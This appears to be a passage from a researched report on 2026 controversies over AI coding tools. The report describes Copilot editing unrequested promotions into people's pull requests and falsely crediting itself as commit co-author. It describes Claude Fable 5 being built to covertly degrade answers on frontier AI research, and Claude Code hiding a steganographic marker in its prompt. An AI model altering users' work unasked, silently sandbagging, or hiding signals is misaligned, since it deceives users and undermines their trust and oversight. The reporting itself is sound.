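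The inquiry also didn't settle the argument about Anthropic's motives. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied any link between the lower default and a shortage of computing power or Mythos, its more advanced model. Anthropic did say that medium effort made users' limits last longer. Saving a subscriber's tokens also saves Anthropic computing power, so outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

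*The Claude Code Nerf* argues that subscriptions make hidden cuts almost inevitable. It cites the analysis's estimate that the March usage would have cost $42,121 at list prices, compared with $400 for the subscription. That difference gives Anthropic a strong incentive to spend less on heavy users, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic did so secretly.

Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Their frustration is understandable, since users with real problems spent weeks being told about settings. Anthropic had been looking into reports since early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults.

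### Two inquiries in 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. In August and early September 2025, users complained about Claude's answers, and Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three bugs in its servers, which InfoQ (2025) summarises. One sent requests to the wrong group of servers and at its worst hour, on August 31, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Another corrupted the output of several models. The third, a compiler fault, affected a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks. As in 2026, the faults overlapped and produced a confusing mix of reports.

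In that postmortem, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic said that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The causes it gave in April 2026 are consistent with that statement, but they differ from the 2025 faults, which were all accidents on the servers. Anthropic had deliberately chosen the medium default and the word limits, and both were in the product around the model, where a user could in principle have found them.

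OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex that autumn. Users had been posting on its forum, and one wrote in *Codex is rapidly degrading* that the agent was almost unusable for even the smallest tasks. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, published on October 31, Tibo (2025) reported that the Codex team blamed the steady decline on a combination of smaller bugs and gradual shifts in behaviour, and had found no single large fault. Compaction, Codex's shortening of long conversations, had encouraged some of these shifts.

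The inquiry missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes a regression that OpenAI shipped on October 1, when a security step began to run before the main program started. The regression was still there on January 8, 2026, when johnzfitch reported it with its cause, a way to reproduce it and benchmarks. A fix followed the next day. Because the Codex client is open source, johnzfitch could trace the problem to a specific pull request. Vanik had far more data about Claude Code's behaviour, but no comparable way to find the change responsible.

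### Whether the reasoning came back

Anthropic doesn't seem to have restored the thinking text by default. Neither Cherny in his replies nor Anthropic in the postmortem offered to, and the release notes for April 10 to 18 list only small substitutes. On April 14, Claude Code began showing "thinking hints" sooner during long operations, and the next day it gained a rotating progress hint. In April, users had to know about the setting to see any thinking text, and it showed them only summaries. Whether Anthropic changed the default later in 2026 is less certain.

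Users disagreed about how much they had lost. Some doubted that the text was a faithful record of Claude's reasoning, and one cited Anthropic's own research, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints to reach its answers but mentioned them only 25% of the time. Another had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing. But several had found the text useful whether or not it was faithful. One noticed missing instructions in their own prompts while reading it. Another had built programs that watched the thinking of unattended agents and interrupted whenever the word "pragmatic" appeared, which in that user's experience always preceded a bad fix.

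## Copilot writes in developers' pull requests and commits (March to August 2026)

Three times in 2026, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub let Copilot, their family of AI coding tools, add content that developers hadn't asked for to the pull requests and commits they share with one another. The resulting complaints differed from the two Claude Code disputes, which were about what an agent showed its user and how well it worked. The companies withdrew all three changes, two of them within days of the first widely read complaint.

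A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, with a description, that others review before somebody merges it into the project. A commit is a smaller, saved set of changes with a short message and an author's name. Colleagues generally assume that the person named on a pull request or commit wrote its description or message.

### Product tips in pull requests

On March 30 Zach Manson, a software developer in Melbourne, found that Copilot had added a product recommendation to the description of a pull request. A colleague had asked Copilot to correct a typo there, which it did. The added line recommended starting Copilot tasks "from anywhere on your macOS or Windows machine with Raycast", another company's search tool. "This is horrific," Manson wrote, in a post that Windows Latest (2026) quotes.

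GitHub had been adding such tips for months, but only to pull requests that Copilot had created. When developers called on Copilot from a colleague's pull request, it initially opened a second pull request on top of the original. GitHub's *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (2025) said the original would "remain untouched" until the developer accepted the proposed changes. From March 24, 2026, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), Copilot worked directly in the existing pull request and opened a separate one only if asked. The code that added tips evidently kept running whenever Copilot did a job, so the tips began to appear in descriptions that people had written.

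Users worked out most of this in a few hours, in pavo-etc's Hacker News thread, *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*. At first, several suspected Raycast. One had seen the same text on GitLab, a rival site, so GitHub seemed not to be responsible, but another replied that the GitLab example looked like an import from GitHub. Users then searched for a hidden marker that precedes each tip, and its text mentioned the Copilot coding agent. A Raycast employee wrote that the company had learned of the tips from the thread. The link in the Raycast tip led to GitHub's own documentation, so GitHub was mainly promoting Copilot.

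Two counts of the affected pull requests circulated, and Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub* gives both. A search for the Raycast sentence returned over 11,000 pull requests. A search for the hidden marker, which picks up every tip regardless of subject, returned 1.5 million, dating back to May 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) at one point mistakenly gives the smaller number for the marker.

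Neither search gives the number of human pull requests to which Copilot added tips, which is what people were angry about. One user in pavo-etc's thread objected that Copilot had created the 1.5 million pull requests itself, and that their users knew what they were getting. That is probably true of nearly all of them, since Copilot had been editing other people's pull requests for only six days. The 11,000 may also include many of Copilot's own pull requests, and it leaves out any human ones that received a tip about Slack or Jira instead. GitHub could have counted the human pull requests, but it doesn't seem to have published a figure.

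GitHub gave two explanations that sound quite different. Tim Rogers, a product manager on the Copilot team, replied on Hacker News that the tips were meant to teach developers new ways to use the agent, and that "on reflection, this was the wrong judgement call". Users copied his reply into bundie's thread, *Over 1.5 million GitHub PRs have had ads injected into them*. Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president for developer relations, also criticised the behaviour on X, saying it was "icky" once Copilot could work on any pull request. By the next day, however, Woodward was telling journalists that a "programming logic issue" had made a tip appear in the wrong context, and that GitHub "does not and does not plan to include advertisements".

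Both accounts can be true. Someone at GitHub decided to put tips in Copilot's pull requests, and apparently nobody thought to turn the tips off when Copilot started working in other people's pull requests. The bug explains Manson's case well, but not why GitHub also removed the tips from Copilot's own pull requests, where they had been appearing as intended. Neowin's *GitHub Copilot ads in PRs were due to a "programming logic issue"* reports Woodward's assurance that the tips were off for good. Rogers's explanation fits the removal better because it treats the tips themselves as the mistake.

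Users also argued at length about whether a tip is an advertisement. Woodward said that GitHub had no commercial arrangement with Raycast, and some users concluded that the tip was not an advertisement. Others answered that a company promoting its own product is still advertising. The better objection was that Copilot put the tip into a description already published under Manson's name. One user pointed out that a mail program that adds a promotional signature at least shows it in the draft, so the sender can delete it.

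### The co-author line

The second change affected VS Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor. By convention, developers credit a collaborator by ending the commit message with a line that begins "Co-authored-by". Version 1.110, released in March, included a setting, `git.addAICoAuthor`, that adds such a line for Copilot when AI has contributed to the code. The setting was off by default. According to It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*, a Microsoft product manager submitted a pull request in April that changed only the default, from `off` to `all`, and Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team merged it on April 16.

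The `all` setting counts any use of AI, including inline completions, the short suggestions that appear as a developer types. One affected user, adithyassekhar, at first claimed in *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author* not to use Copilot at all, and noticed the co-author line only after opening a pull request. Another user tested VS Code and found that it added the line only when autocomplete had contributed something. adithyassekhar then traced the credit to a suggested typo fix in a changelog. A third user, who had accepted a single variable name, argued that if this counts as co-authorship, every tool that reformats code should be credited too.

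That explanation didn't cover every case. Other developers got the line with VS Code's AI features switched off, and one got it after discarding Copilot's suggested commit message and writing a new one. Developers couldn't catch the line before committing, because VS Code added it after they finished the message and never showed it in the editing box.

Microsoft announced the new default, but late and not very prominently. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026), the release notes of April 29, has a short entry headed "Copilot added as a Git co-author by default". The entry isn't among the six highlights at the top, and one user complained that the highlights linked to the items on either side of it. Another user, adithyassekhar, had the new default while still on version 1.117, so at least some users had it before they could read about it. The notes mention only "chat and agent workflows",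 but heise online's *WTF* reports that the pull request's overview also covered inline completions. Someone who read only the notes might therefore not have expected Copilot to be credited for a typo fix.

Vasyura apologised on Hacker News for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. He denied any "ill intent by evil corporation" and said that some customers expect an editor to label AI-generated code, as many similar tools do. A second pull request set the default back to `off`, for release in version 1.119, and fixed the bug that had credited Copilot with work it hadn't done.

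Vasyura was right that some developers want such labels. In bundie's thread about the tips, a good number said they liked it when Claude Code added itself as a co-author. Some wanted to know which changes to review more carefully, one wanted to study how well AI-written code held up over time, and one wanted to avoid software written with AI. These people arguably had the most to lose from VS Code's mistake, because a label that appears on handwritten code, or after a developer accepts a single suggested comma, can't help anyone decide what to review.

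### Why a false line in a commit matters

A commit message is harder to correct than a pull request description. Git, the program that stores the history, calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, including the message. Changing the message produces a new commit with a new identifier, and every later commit built on it changes too. Anyone with a copy of the old history then has to reconcile it with the new one, so teams usually avoid rewriting commits they have shared.

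At 3GPP, the body that develops standards for mobile networks, a developer opened the issue *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* because VS Code had added a line crediting Copilot to one commit. The correction took a separate merge request, GitLab's term for a pull request, and *Resolve "Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code"* shows that it also went to a reviewer. That is a fair amount of work for one line of text, and most people who got the line presumably left it there.

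The legal worry is that a "Co-authored-by" line could cast doubt on who owns the code. One commenter in pavo-etc's thread noted that, according to the US Copyright Office, what an AI produces from a person's prompts can't be copyrighted, with some caveats. Open-source licences such as the GPL rely on copyright, because the owner permits copying on certain conditions. Nobody can enforce those conditions on code that nobody owns. The line doesn't settle who owns the code, and a court would presumably want to know what Copilot had contributed. But the other side in a dispute could cite the line as evidence, and the developer might have to show, years later, that the code was handwritten.

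Two developers in bundie's thread argued about whether accurate labels would help in such a dispute. One suggested that a project could use tags on its AI-written code to show that people wrote the rest. The other replied that a missing tag doesn't prove AI wasn't used. Because VS Code's detection was faulty, a tag was also weak evidence that AI had been used.

Some people were more immediately concerned about their jobs. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* takes its title from one user's reaction to the false credits. In the March discussion, a developer had already described how a manager could open GitHub, see an AI credited on hundreds of commits and decide that the team could be smaller or cheaper. Open-source contributors run a related risk, since some maintainers turn down AI-written code and might reject a handwritten change because it credits an AI.

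### Copilot as a default reviewer

On July 20 GitHub began charging for Code Quality, a service that looks for code likely to be unreliable or hard to maintain. The service relies heavily on CodeQL, a program that checks code against fixed rules. When a customer switched the service on for a repository, GitHub also created a ruleset called "Code Quality Copilot review for default branch", which made Copilot a reviewer on every pull request into the project's main branch. Copilot also reviewed drafts, and it reviewed again after each new push (an upload of further commits).

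The July ruleset switched on all of these options at once. GitHub had previously left the choice to administrators. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) told them to enable whatever matched their "signal-to-noise preferences", and suggested starting with one review when a pull request is opened and adding reviews of new pushes only for critical branches.

It could also cost money. In a notice on June 16, GitHub (2026) set the price at $10 a month for each active committer, plus usage-based charges for AI features, and named Copilot code review as the most familiar of these features. GitHub's launch announcement (2026) repeated the base price and listed the new features, but didn't mention that enabling the service would add a reviewer. A customer who read both would have known that Copilot reviews cost extra, but not that GitHub would request them automatically.

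On August 7, 18 days after the launch, GitHub reversed the default, explaining, "You told us that adding a reviewer should be your choice." It stopped creating the ruleset for new customers and turned off the three review settings in existing rulesets that customers hadn't edited. It left edited rulesets alone, which avoids overriding deliberate choices but may leave automatic reviews running for customers who had changed something else. GitHub now tells customers in Code Quality's documentation to enable Copilot's reviews separately if they want them.

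It's unclear who told GitHub this, or how. The Reddit discussion described in InfoQ's *GitHub Code Quality Targets Maintainability as AI-Generated Code Increases* (2026) was about price and which plans included the service. Code Quality is sold to organisations, which can complain to a support desk or an account manager, so the decisive complaints may never have been public. More than 10,000 enterprises had used the preview version, so GitHub would have received many support requests if even a small share of them had complained.

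### Why the company gave way quickly

| Change | Began | Withdrawn | What was left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tips in other people's pull requests | March 24 | March 30 | GitHub promised only that future pull requests would be free of tips |
| Copilot as co-author by default | April 16 (merged) | Early May, for version 1.119 | An optional setting, and false credits in existing commits |
| Copilot as default reviewer | July 20 | August 7 | A ruleset with its settings off, or unchanged if the customer had edited it |

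These reversals went further than Anthropic's response over file names, which kept the new default and changed what an existing option did. This was partly because the evidence was so simple. Ben Vanik's case against Claude Code rested on numbers from thousands of session files, and people could reasonably dispute what they meant. Manson posted a screenshot, and anyone who doubted it could search GitHub for the same sentence and find thousands of examples. The co-author line was just as easy to check. Because VS Code is developed in public, users could also find the pull request that had changed the default and see who had approved it. With this evidence available, Microsoft could hardly have answered that users were imagining things or had chosen the wrong settings.

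Public evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewer default left much less of it. Many of the affected repositories were probably private, and there was no obvious outcry, yet GitHub still backed down in under three weeks. As with the other two changes, nobody needed any expertise to notice this one. Every member of a team could see Copilot's name on a pull request and ask who had added it.

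GitHub also gave up little by undoing the changes. Removing the tips lost it some free promotion, and the other two reversals mostly meant restoring the previous default while keeping the feature available. By comparison, reversing Claude Code's lower reasoning effort required more computing for every user who stayed on the default. In the same week as the tips, GitHub announced that it would train its models on individual Copilot users' prompts and code unless they opted out, and it kept that policy, which was more valuable to it.

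## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research requests (June 2026)

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which would give less effective help with requests about developing frontier AI models, the most advanced kind, without telling the user. Unlike Copilot's tips and co-author lines, which were visible in pull requests and commits, this limit was meant to be invisible to users. People learned of it from the model's system card, the document in which a laboratory reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. About a day later, after heavy criticism, Anthropic kept the limit but agreed to tell users whenever it applied.

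### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card. The model has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. To make Fable 5 safe enough for everyone else, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. The launch announcement, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, described three categories of flagged requests: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). If a request seemed to fall into one of these categories, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

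Page 13 of the card included a fourth category, "frontier LLM development", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It covered work such as building the software for a model's initial training, spreading that training across many machines, or designing chips for machine learning. Much of this is programming, so a researcher might well give it to a coding agent.

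Fable 5 would not hand these requests over to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage, which names three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves.

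Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, quotes Anthropic's assurance that Claude "will still respond helpfully to user requests". That promise is odd, since Anthropic was deliberately weakening the answers. Anthropic presumably meant that Claude would not refuse or change its manner.

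Anthropic said it added the limits because its models might speed up AI development in general and, in particular, help other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic wanted a technical limit that would also restrict the companies most willing to break those terms.

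### The objections

A Hacker News reader called bkjlblh quoted the passage in the thread *System Card* 52 minutes after the card was posted there. Jonathon Ready wrote an article about the passage, which Willison linked to the next day.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism of the limits from open-source researchers, who often disagree with Anthropic, and from AI safety experts, who usually don't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called the loss of access "appalling". He said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, and described a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him as "categorically misaligned AI". Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

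Other critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic would still use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its lead. He thought it would be safer to let others use the model for that research and have the leading laboratory give up doing so. The developer mkotlikov wrote in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the model would sabotage its own work when a request might compete with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

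Some of the criticism probably overstated the limit's reach. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined Claude becoming "a bit dumb" when somebody asked for help with AI for Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's examples were much narrower. But his fear was not unreasonable, because a researcher in his example would have had no way of knowing whether a request had triggered the limit.

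### The case for hiding the limit

Anthropic explained its thinking only when it changed the policy. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the explanation from ClaudeDevs, an Anthropic account on X. Anthropic's main point was that "visible safeguards can be probed", since somebody who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. A visible classifier therefore has to catch many rewordings, which takes time to get right. Violators have little to test against if they can't tell whether they have triggered the safeguard, so Anthropic could target a hidden classifier more narrowly, release the model sooner and flag very few innocent requests by mistake.

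The argument is reasonable, and the part about false positives also serves honest users. But hiding the limit arguably protected less against determined violators than it seems to. Anthropic had published the limit's existence, so a rival laboratory would know to look for it, and companies that train frontier models routinely compare different models' outputs. A graduate student working on the same subject is much less likely to do this.

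Honest users also couldn't tell whether a poor answer from Fable 5, such as a bad design for a training run, came from a hard problem, an ordinary mistake by the model or interference by Anthropic. Understanding AI describes critics who worried about benchmarks for the same reason. An academic who tested Fable 5 on AI research tasks couldn't have separated the model's ability from the limit's effect.

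Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because users can't report being wrongly flagged if they don't know it happened. The visible filters made plenty of mistakes, but people could find them. On June 10, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal response. With a hidden limit, the public would have had to take Anthropic's word that it flagged very few innocent requests.

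In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, Mowshowitz calls keeping the limit secret a serious mistake but defends Anthropic's right to stop others from using its models to develop frontier models, even if the motive is partly competitive. This seems to me the better reading of the dispute only if "right" means what a company may do with its own product.

 Howard's objection, that the limit would widen Anthropic's lead, remains either way.

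### What Anthropic changed

Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in a statement to the press, and apologised.

| | As released on June 9 | As announced on June 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests covered | Frontier LLM development | The same category |
| Response | A less effective answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8, or a blocked request |
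| Notice to the user | None | Every time |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic | No figure in the revised section |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised on June 11, describes how different products handle flagged requests. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers the request and the user sees which model responded. The Messages API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude, blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can then retry with another model themselves or choose to have Anthropic's servers do it.

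Under the original policy, users would have kept talking to Fable 5 while Anthropic weakened its answers. The replacement policy was to switch them to a less capable model. Press coverage confused the two policies. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), for example, describes the switch as the original limit.

Lambert had asked in his first post why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for other subjects. Anthropic's change was close to what he had suggested. Lambert gave Anthropic credit for changing course quickly but wrote that it had not fully repaired trust. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

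Anthropic warned that the change might lead to more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers, as its argument for a hidden limit had implied. In the revised card, it acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and promised to make detection more precise.

Anthropic told Fortune it was also keeping the limit to prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips and erode an American advantage. The revised section of the card doesn't mention this reason, but repeats the original concern about speeding up less careful developers.

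The revised card no longer contains the passage that caused the dispute. But the changelog records that Anthropic replaced it, and Willison, Lambert and others had copied the original text.

### Whether users could have found the limit themselves

Fable 5's critics needed only to read the card, whereas Ben Vanik had to work from thousands of session files. The headline of Dent (2026), *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, implies that damage had already been done, but the critics Goldman quotes were reacting to Anthropic's description, not to bad answers they had received.

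Without the disclosure, the usual ways of inspecting a coding agent would have been of little use, because Anthropic would have modified the prompt or the model on its own servers. A proxy, for example, would have recorded an ordinary request and an ordinary-looking answer.

Statistical testing had a better chance of revealing the limits. Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of requests to be concentrated in very few organisations. If those organisations made up 0.1% of the total and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. They probably sent far more than average, which would make the share smaller, but some might still have noticed that Fable 5 was oddly weak at one kind of work. They could then have compared it with Opus 4.8 on that work and on other programming tasks.

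A gap would have been grounds for suspicion but not proof, because models are often better at some tasks than others. A comparison with Mythos 5, which has the same weights, would have been more convincing, but only Anthropic's partners had access to that model. Even with access, the comparison would have helped only if Mythos 5 didn't have the same limit.

Users would probably not have noticed the limit through strange behaviour in the model. According to the revised card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. However, Anthropic monitored for signs of distress during development and found no increase in the version it launched.

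An episode in July suggests how much easier a fallback is to diagnose. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 on June 12 after a US export-control directive (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that the model was back by July 1 with a new classifier. Many users thought it had become less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking group took a day to show that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

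Fallbacks can also be counted. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a command-line environment, Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. If Anthropic had secretly weakened those answers instead, an outside tester would have seen the lower score without the fallback count that helps explain it.

Nobody had long to look for the hidden limits, since Anthropic announced a replacement for them the day after release and suspended the model two days later. With more time, affected researchers might well have become suspicious, but proving that the limits existed would probably have required a leak or an admission.

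### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

It is unclear whether the limit still applies in later models. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, describe safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but don't mention frontier AI development. The card also has no equivalent of the section on novel safeguards where Anthropic had disclosed the limit. For Fable 5.2, released on November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again names cybersecurity and biology in explaining how Fable differs from Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the difference as "primarily" in those two fields.

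These descriptions are weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the limit. The summary of the original Fable 5 card also named only biology and cybersecurity as examples, and the rest were on page 13. If Anthropic applied the same limit to both Fable and Mythos, the limit wouldn't appear in a list of differences between them.

These documents show no sign that Anthropic went back to hiding the limit. The clearest commitment is still the one from June, that users would see a notice every time. A user who never sees a notice can't tell whether the limit is gone, hidden or not triggered.

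## Claude Code's leaked source and hidden user marker (March to July 2026)

Anthropic meant to apply Fable 5's hidden limits on its own servers, where users couldn't have seen them. It had already hidden a marker in Claude Code's client, which runs on users' machines. From April to the end of June 2026, if a user had pointed the client at a server other than Anthropic's, it could record a possible link to China by changing the punctuation of one sentence in the system prompt. Developers who read the client's code made this public around June 30, about 89 days after the marker appeared. The delay is surprising because Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Code's entire source code two days before the marker appeared, and many people had been reading it.

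### The leak of March 31

Anthropic compresses Claude Code before publishing it, which strips out comments and replaces meaningful names with short ones. A source map links the compressed program to the original code so that engineers can trace a fault to the right line. On March 31, Anthropic mistakenly included a source map in version 2.1.88. According to Trend Micro, the file was 59.8 MB and contained the complete original code. The Slop News reports instead that the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, with roughly 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files.

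Security researcher Chaofan Shou discovered the file. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and denied that there had been a security breach. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that this was the company's second such accident in days. The first had revealed its unreleased Mythos model. GitHub users soon made more than 41,500 copies of the code, far more than Anthropic's takedown notices removed. Within 24 hours, criminals were offering fake copies that contained password-stealing malware.

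Outside developers had already worked out much about the client before the leak. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) argues that the leak's new information was the roadmap. *Inside Claude Code* lists features that Anthropic had switched off in the published version, including Kairos, an agent that would always run in the background, and Buddy, a character that comments on the user's work.

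Parts of the roadmap were accurate. Anthropic announced Buddy in its release notes the next day, as "a small creature that watches you code", and mentioned Ultraplan, another feature on the roadmap, on April 10. The roadmap also included a voice interface, but Anthropic had already disclosed it by describing a fix to it in the March 26 notes.

### Swearing and "undercover mode"

One smaller discovery that attracted a lot of attention was that Claude Code compared each prompt with a fixed list of swear words and complaints, such as "this sucks", and recorded any match in its usage log. A member of the Claude Code team confirmed this on X and said Anthropic used the matches as a sign that users were having a bad experience.

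The Scientific American headline *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* is close to the truth, although Claude Code could detect only the phrases on its list. The code didn't show that anyone at Anthropic was reading prompts, or that Claude treated angry users differently. A yes-or-no mark is also consistent with Anthropic's assurance that its logs contain no code or file paths. Still, users might not have expected the log to include a judgement about their mood.

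The other discovery was "undercover mode", a set of instructions for Claude to keep internal information, such as the code names of unreleased models, out of commits and pull requests to public code. Finisky explains in *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* that the mode existed only in the version for Anthropic's staff, who often contribute to public projects. Anthropic's build process removed it from the version that customers install, so nobody could have found it by unpacking that version.

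Scientific American drew a broader conclusion, that AI tools are "concealing their own role in the work they help produce". This was partly right about the copies used by Anthropic's staff, where the instructions protected company secrets but also told Claude not to credit itself as a co-author or mention that it was an AI. A project that rejects AI-written code, or wants it labelled, could therefore have received unlabelled contributions from Anthropic, though the leaked code doesn't show whether any did. Nothing in the code suggested that customers' copies hid Claude's involvement, and in those copies Claude Code was known for adding itself as a co-author.

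### The marker in the date line

*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026), published on June 30, described a hidden marker that the developer Thereallo found while inspecting version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons. A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, had apparently found the marker slightly earlier, since The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits that user with exposing it first.

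Claude Code tells the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." If the user had set a custom server address, the client compared the server's name with a list of domains, searched the name for certain keywords, and checked the computer's time zone before writing this sentence.

Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries in the list of domains. They included Chinese companies like Baidu and ByteDance, and sites that appeared to resell or relay access to Claude. One entry was "cn", which covers every address under China's national domain. The 11 keywords were mostly names associated with Chinese AI developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

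If the server's name matched the domains, the keywords or both, the client replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three nearly identical characters. If the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, the client wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. With four possible apostrophes and two date formats, the sentence could carry eight different messages, but a person reading it would see only the date. Hiding a message in something that looks ordinary is called steganography.

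Most users were unaffected. The client skipped all three checks if it was connecting to Anthropic's usual address, as Thereallo's was. A custom address alone didn't change the date line. For example, a company in Germany that sent its requests through its own server would have sent the normal line unless the server's name was on the list or contained a keyword.

Thereallo thought the marker mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things", but the code seems to have applied it more narrowly. It would still have marked requests from some innocent users, such as developers who use Claude Code with DeepSeek's models instead of Anthropic's.

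But those requests went to DeepSeek, and Anthropic would normally never have received them. The marker could reach Anthropic only if the server in between forwarded the prompt to Claude. A reseller would do this, and so would a company collecting Claude's answers to train its own model. Schmalbach pointed this out and said that the inspection hadn't included live traffic. The code showed what the client wrote into the prompt, but not what Anthropic did when it received a marked request.

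Schmalbach found that this part of the client didn't look up the user's public IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet) or check for a VPN, a service that disguises that address. The code that Thereallo published doesn't block anyone either. Some reports claimed more, including KOCPC's *Claude Code exposed for having built-in hidden detection code* (2026), whose headline says that Claude Code blocked users after detecting IP addresses from certain regions. Anthropic could have blocked marked users from its servers, but that would have been a separate step, and there is no public evidence of it.

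If the client had the user's email address, the same code also added it to the prompt in an ordinary English sentence. An email address identifies a person far better than a time zone does. The complaints were mainly about the disguise and the targeting rather than the amount of information.

### Was the marker in the leaked code?

Almost certainly not. Schmalbach compared several published versions and found the change between 2.1.90 and 2.1.91.

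| Version | Date | Date line in Schmalbach's check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1.88 (the leaked version) | March 31 | Not checked |
| 2.1.90 | April 1 | Plain |
| 2.1.91 | April 2 | Marker present |
| 2.1.196 | Late June | Marker present |

The leaked version could have contained the marker only if Anthropic had removed it by April 1 and restored it on April 2. An Anthropic engineer later dated the experiment to March, which is slightly inconsistent with this timeline. Anthropic may have begun the experiment internally or on its servers before adding it to the public client, or the engineer may have been off by a couple of days.

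The people who read the leaked source in early April didn't overlook the marker, because they were reading version 2.1.88, which predated it. But a developer could have used that code to work out what many of the shortened names in 2.1.91 meant, and then concentrated on the differences. Nobody seems to have done this, or at least not closely enough to notice a change to the date, perhaps because much of the published interest was in unreleased features.

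Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.91 listed 13 changes, including a fix to a keyboard shortcut in some terminals, but did not mention the marker. Anthropic had also encoded the lists of domains and keywords, so a developer who searched the client for "deepseek" would have found nothing. The encoding was too weak to stop anyone who found the function from reading the lists.

Other ways of checking the client would probably have missed the marker too. Every version would have sent the same plain sentence when using the usual server address, so neither Mario Zechner's cchistory website nor a proxy would have shown a difference. Even a user whose requests were marked could easily have mistaken the slashes for a regional date format.

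Developers therefore had to find the marker in the code, which was harder to read after Anthropic moved to a native binary in April. Schmalbach still found the function in JavaScript embedded in the Linux version, and Thereallo found it in an installed copy that Anthropic had signed on June 29.

### Anthropic's explanation

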